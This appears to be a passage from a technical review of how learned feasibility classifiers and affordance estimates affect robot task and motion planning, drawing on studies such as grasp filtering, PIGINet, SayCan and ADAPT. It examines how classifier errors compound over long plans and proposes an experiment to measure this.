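Ansari and colleagues trained a classifier to check grasps faster, using 2.7 million labelled grasps on 88 scanned objects in 190 cluttered scenes. They counted a grasp as feasible if the arm could take up both the grasping position and one 10 cm away, the planner found a path from the arm's resting position to that second position, and the arm could then move in a straight line to the grasp without a collision. The classifier takes the grasp and a depth camera's point cloud and returns a score in about 7 milliseconds.

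The researchers tested their best classifier on objects it hadn't seen in training and then on two harder kinds of scene. One kind was denser, with 27 familiar objects compared with about 9 in an ordinary scene. The other kind had 19 or 20 unfamiliar objects in new layouts.

| Test | Feasible grasps accepted | Infeasible grasps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Novel objects, ordinary scenes | 98.5% | 97.1% |
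| Denser scenes | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| Unseen scenes | 81.1% | 88.2% |

The classifier worked well in crowded scenes but much less well in unfamiliar surroundings, where it rejected almost one feasible grasp in five. It did even worse when the researchers rotated the scene and the grasp together by 180 degrees around the robot's vertical axis, which reduced the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.54, little better than chance. Turning every scene to a standard orientation before classifying it raised the AUROC to 0.990. A high average test score therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter will work in a slightly different room.

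Some grasps labelled "infeasible" may be possible, because the label can mean only that the planner found no path within 10,000 iterations. A classifier trained on such labels learns the limits of the planner as well as those of the arm. *Optimizing Robotic Placement via Grasp-Dependent Feasibility Prediction* (2025) describes a related problem. Its classifier sometimes judged correctly that a placement was possible, but the lower-level motion planner didn't find a path within its budget.

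### Discarding grasps or ranking them

Ansari and colleagues tried two ways of using the scores. In one, they discarded every grasp that scored below a threshold and ran the motion planner on the rest. In the other, they kept all the grasps and ran the planner on the highest-scoring ones first.

| Use of the scores | Time without scores | Time with scores | Feasible grasps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
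| Discard low scores, then check all the others | 5,470 s for 5,568 grasps | 600 s for 1,743 grasps | 92.3% |
| Check in order of score until one works | 820 ms | 201 ms | 100% |

Discarding candidates made checking a whole set 9.1 times faster, and ranking them made finding one feasible grasp 4.1 times faster. A robot that needs only one grasp gets most of the benefit from ranking, since the highest-scoring grasp was feasible 94.8% of the time. In all 18 test runs on denser and unseen scenes, at least one of the five highest-scoring grasps was feasible, even though a fixed threshold would have discarded many good ones.

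In the discarding test, the filter wrongly discarded 7.7% of the feasible grasps, compared with the 1.5% that the accuracy on novel objects would suggest. About 25% of the candidates were feasible, so the 1,743 grasps that passed the filter must have included around 480 infeasible ones, or 11% of all infeasible candidates. The filter therefore had higher rates of both errors than the classifier in the first table. A stricter threshold would have discarded more feasible grasps but admitted fewer infeasible ones, so the threshold alone can't explain the difference. The test may have used another version of the classifier or a harder sample.

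The paper concludes that the classifier speeds up planning while keeping the planner complete, meaning that it will eventually find a solution if one exists. This is true if the planner uses the classifier only to rank options, but not if it also uses it to discard them.

### From lost grasps to lost plans

A loss of 7.7% seems small for one grasp, but a long plan needs many. If the errors are independent, as in the earlier calculation, a single ten-step solution survives with probability

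$$(1-0.077)^{10} \approx 0.45$$

With the 1.5% loss on novel objects it would be 86%, and with the 18.9% loss in unseen scenes only 12%.

These figures are pessimistic because a robot can usually pick up an object in several ways. Ansari and colleagues sampled up to 20 grasps per object, and about a quarter were feasible, so an object had up to five good grasps on average. If each of the ten steps has two good grasps and the filter wrongly rejects each one independently, it rejects both in 0.6% of steps. The chance of keeping a complete plan then rises from 45% to 94%, and in unseen scenes from 12% to 70%. The real gain is probably smaller, because errors may cluster on oddly shaped objects.

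The robot can also replan. In *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024), the planner samples new grasps and placements when a plan is infeasible. After enough failures, it looks for a new skeleton. Replanning helps with an omission as long as the filter accepts one of the alternatives.

*Accelerating Integrated Task and Motion Planning with Neural Feasibility Checking* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) provides a rough test of how pessimistic the formula is. A simulated arm has to move a box that stands between two taller ones. It can pick up boxes only from above, so it must first move the taller boxes out of the way. Before each call to the motion planner, a classifier uses a depth image of the area around the box to reject plans with a step that seems infeasible.

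The planner solved all 100 test scenes without the classifier. Adding the classifier cut the average number of motion-planning problems per scene from 26 to 2 and the time spent on them by 63.5%, but it made 8 scenes unsolvable by rejecting actions that were possible.

The classifier was 93.6% accurate overall and wrongly called an action infeasible in 2.74% of the test cases. Only about 21% of the cases in the dataset were feasible, so it rejected roughly 13% of the feasible actions. The task takes at least six actions, three pick-ups and three put-downs. If each had a 13% chance of being wrongly rejected and the planner had no alternatives, only about 44% of the scenes would have stayed solvable, but 92% did. The classifier may have been more accurate than average on these scenes, but the planner could also put the boxes down in many different places. In some settings, the researchers found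 that symbolic planning took slightly longer with the classifier because the classifier rejected correct plans and the planner had to find others.

This is the clearest evidence from robotics that omissions matter. A fairly accurate filter made 8% of the tasks impossible, which is a serious but limited loss of reliability.

### When one step blocks another

A grasp that works now may make a later step impossible. *Learning to Correct Mistakes* (Sung, Wang and Stone, 2022) studies a task in which a robot packs objects into a cabinet with one open side. If the robot puts the first few near the entrance, nothing else will fit, although each placement was feasible when the robot made it. A filter that judges one action at a time can't detect this kind of error.

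When a planner reaches a dead end, it usually backtracks, trying alternatives for the most recent action, then for the one before it, and so on. This wastes a lot of work when the first placement was the mistake. Sung and colleagues trained networks to predict which earlier action caused the dead end, so that the search could return directly to it. In the packing task, the best network cut the average number of search nodes from 4,414 to 2,062. In another task, where the robot had to clear boxes from its path, the number fell from about 210,000 to 425.

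The networks achieved this even though they identified the right action in only 39% to 44% of the dead ends in the packing task. A wrong guess sends the search back to the wrong step but doesn't forbid any action, so it is far less damaging than an omission from a fixed filter.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares planners that check whole sequences of skills with planners that choose one skill at a time. In a simulated tabletop environment, those that chose one skill at a time completed many intermediate goals but very few full tasks, because an early choice often made a later step impossible.

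### PIGINet

PIGINet, a network that Yang, Garrett and colleagues (2022) presented in *Sequence-Based Plan Feasibility Prediction for Efficient Task and Motion Planning*, also evaluates whole plans. It takes a symbolic plan, the goal, the initial state and images of the objects, and estimates the probability that the motion planner can carry out the plan. It makes only one prediction per plan, so its errors don't multiply with every step, but a single wrong prediction can rule out a whole plan.

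The planner generated up to 100 different plans, discarded those with a score below 0.5 and tried the rest from highest score to lowest. This cut the total running time by 80% on simple problems in which a robot put food into fridges, and by 10% to 50% on problems in larger kitchens. The planner usually tried only one to four infeasible plans before it found a solution, whereas without the network it sometimes tried dozens.

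Yang and colleagues set no limit on total running time, so every planner eventually solved every problem, and the success rates don't show how often PIGINet rejected good plans. If the network rejected a good plan, the planner could keep generating new ones, and the error would only add running time. The 80% time saving already includes any such delays, which suggests that they were small on the fridge problems, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a fixed budget.

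PIGINet's training labels also combined feasibility with usefulness, so the model learned to predict a mix of the two. A plan counted as infeasible if the motion planner didn't complete it before a timeout or if it involved objects irrelevant to the task.

Yang and colleagues note that a planner that discards plans is no longer guaranteed to find a solution. They propose restoring the guarantee by spending less time on plans the network scores low instead of rejecting them, but they report no test of this change. If the planner gives these plans a tenth of its time, the search takes about 11% longer when the network is right, and the planner still reaches a solution when the network has scored the only good plan low. The corrected filter of Khetarpal and colleagues does much the same for single actions.

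### Robots that follow instructions in words

A robot that takes spoken or written instructions needs another kind of feasibility judgement. A language model can suggest sensible steps for cleaning up a spill, but it may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. SayCan, the system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, was an early attempt to solve this. Its language model estimates how likely each of the robot's skills is to be the right next step, and a separate value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the current state. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

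$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\text{success}\mid s,\pi)\; p(\text{right next step}\mid \text{instruction},\pi)$$

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" a probability of 0.3. If there is no sponge in view, the estimated chances of success might be 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. An action with a low estimated chance of success can still be chosen if the language model gives it a high enough probability, unless the estimate is close to zero.

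Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged whether the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction. Eleven of the instructions tested whether the robot accounted for its current situation, such as already holding the can it had to put on the counter.

| Method | Correct plans, all 101 instructions | Correct plans, 11 instructions about the current situation |
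|---|---|---|
| Language model and affordance scores | 84% | 64% |
| Language model writes freely, and each step becomes the most similar skill | 74% | 36% |
| Language model scores only | 67% | 18% |

The affordance scores helped most where one would expect, although 64% and 18% of eleven instructions are only seven and two. Ahn and colleagues attribute 35% of the errors to the affordance scores and 65% to the language model, so wrong affordances made about 6% of the plans fail. A current language model would probably make fewer errors than the early one used here, which would leave affordance errors as a larger share of the total.

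SayCan picks one skill, carries it out and picks the next, without searching ahead or predicting what will follow. The comparison is therefore good evidence that feasibility judgements improve a robot's choices, but it can't show how errors in those judgements affect a search with a fixed budget. The robot completed 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen. In a real kitchen, it planned 81% correctly but completed only 60%, because its skills sometimes failed even when the plan was correct.

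### When what an object allows changes without notice

SayCan's kitchen presented few unexpected problems. In *ADAPT*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed a simulated household benchmark, DynAfford, to test what happens when objects aren't ready to use. A microwave may be occupied, a pan in use or a cloth dirty, and the instruction doesn't mention it. The agent has to notice the problem and then wait or clean the object first.

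The researchers tested existing agents with and without ADAPT, a module that compares the current view with pictures of the same kind of object in a usable and an unusable state. If the object seems unusable, the module postpones the planned action and uses a language model to choose what to do in the meantime. The table gives success rates in scenes outside the agents' training data.

| Agent | All objects usable | At least one object not usable at first |
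|---|---|---|
| CAPEAM | 37.05% | 1.41% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 38.24% | 3.65% |
| FILM | 16.73% | 1.82% |
| FILM with ADAPT | 21.51% | 10.75% |

Misjudged affordances account for only part of the drop from 37% to 1.4%. A task with a dirty cup also takes more steps than one with a clean cup. The two sets contain different tasks, too. Tableware appears in 64% of the tasks with unusable objects and 41% of the others. Some failures also involve actions that are physically possible. A robot can put a dirty cloth in a drawer, but the benchmark counts this as a failure because a sensible person would wash the cloth first.

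An agent that wrongly treats an action as possible can fail its task if it doesn't learn from the error. In one example, CAPEAM had to heat an egg in a microwave that was in use. It tried to open the door, failed, and then turned right and left until the episode ended after 797 steps, even though the microwave had become free. With the ADAPT module, it waited, opened the door later and finished in 206 steps. ADAPT can also make things worse. In another case, where a microwave was only half in view, ADAPT misidentified a dishwasher as the microwave, classified it as unavailable and made the robot wait unnecessarily.

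ADAPT's classifier was right about 75% of the time overall, and about 96% of the time for microwaves. To measure how much its errors lowered the success rate, Chen and colleagues compared ADAPT with hand-written rules that had access to the true state of every object in the simulator. CAPEAM succeeded in 6.15% of tasks on its own, 27.69% with ADAPT and 46.15% with the rules. These percentages match 4, 18 and 30 successes out of 65, so the sample was probably small. CAPEAM's own score also differs from the 1.41% in the main results, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined. The gap between 28% and 46% is a useful estimate of the effect of mistaken judgements, but not an exact one, because the rules may also have led to better responses once an object was identified as unusable.

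### Misreading the scene

ADAPT adds a check to agents that otherwise assume an action will work. Many other systems use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to supply the facts a symbolic planner uses to work out which actions apply. A misread fact therefore leads to a wrong affordance. *ViPlan* (2025) reports errors in both directions. If the model wrongly marks a precondition as unmet, the planner can't use a necessary action, and because the model repeats its mistake at later steps, the task reaches a dead end. If the model wrongly marks the precondition as met, the robot may attempt the same impossible action repeatedly.

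The system in *UniPlan* (2026) failed in about 16% of cases. In almost half of those failures (7.49% of all cases), the vision-language model recognized the right objects but misread their states, which left the planner with an unsolvable problem.

*SkillWrapper* (2025) found that a vision-language model judged many facts correctly every time, but judged others correctly only 60% of the time with one of the robots tested. A single wrong fact can make a symbolic plan fail, so the planning results were generally worse than you would expect from the accuracy figures.

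Robots also misjudge whole tasks. In *HELP* (2025), a module that decides whether a household robot can do what someone asks was right 77% of the time. It rejected requests to write computer code, but accepted requests to fold laundry or assemble a jigsaw puzzle, which the robot can't do with its pick-up skills.

Some systems therefore try not to commit to a doubtful judgement. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a robot has to put a book on a shelf, and the camera image makes it look as if the robot is already holding the book. A planner that relies on the image sends the robot to the shelf with an empty gripper. The paper's system plans for both possibilities. It tries to place the book, then goes to the book, grasps it and places it, which works in either case but may waste an action. In *Evidence-Gated Task and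 Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026), the vision-language model can request more observations before deciding whether to plan or give up.

### The experiment that is missing

These studies measure well how often a classifier is wrong and how much time it saves, but provide much less evidence of how planning worsens as the classifier becomes less accurate. Xu and colleagues compared a single filter with no filter. Chen and colleagues compared inferred states with true ones, but also changed the rules for responding to them. Khetarpal and colleagues used filters of differing accuracy in their three-block experiment, but did not control which errors the filters made.

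*Active Learning of Abstract Plan Feasibility* (2021) describes one of the few experiments in which a real robot used different feasibility models for the same tasks. A robot arm built 400 towers of blocks over 55 hours to learn which towers it could build. The researchers then had it build towers chosen using the learned model, a physics calculation without noise, and a simulation with simple noise. But the feasibility model here itself predicts whether a tower will stand, so changing it changes the world model as well as the filter.

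A direct test would need a simulator that predicts every movement correctly and a filter whose errors the researchers can set. They could start from labels like those of Ansari and colleagues, mislabel a chosen share of the feasible grasps as infeasible or of the infeasible ones as feasible, and run the same planner with several time limits. They could then check whether success on long tasks with few alternative grasps declines gradually, as it would if spare grasps and replanning made up for most of the wrongly excluded grasps, or collapses as in the Google DeepMind illustration.
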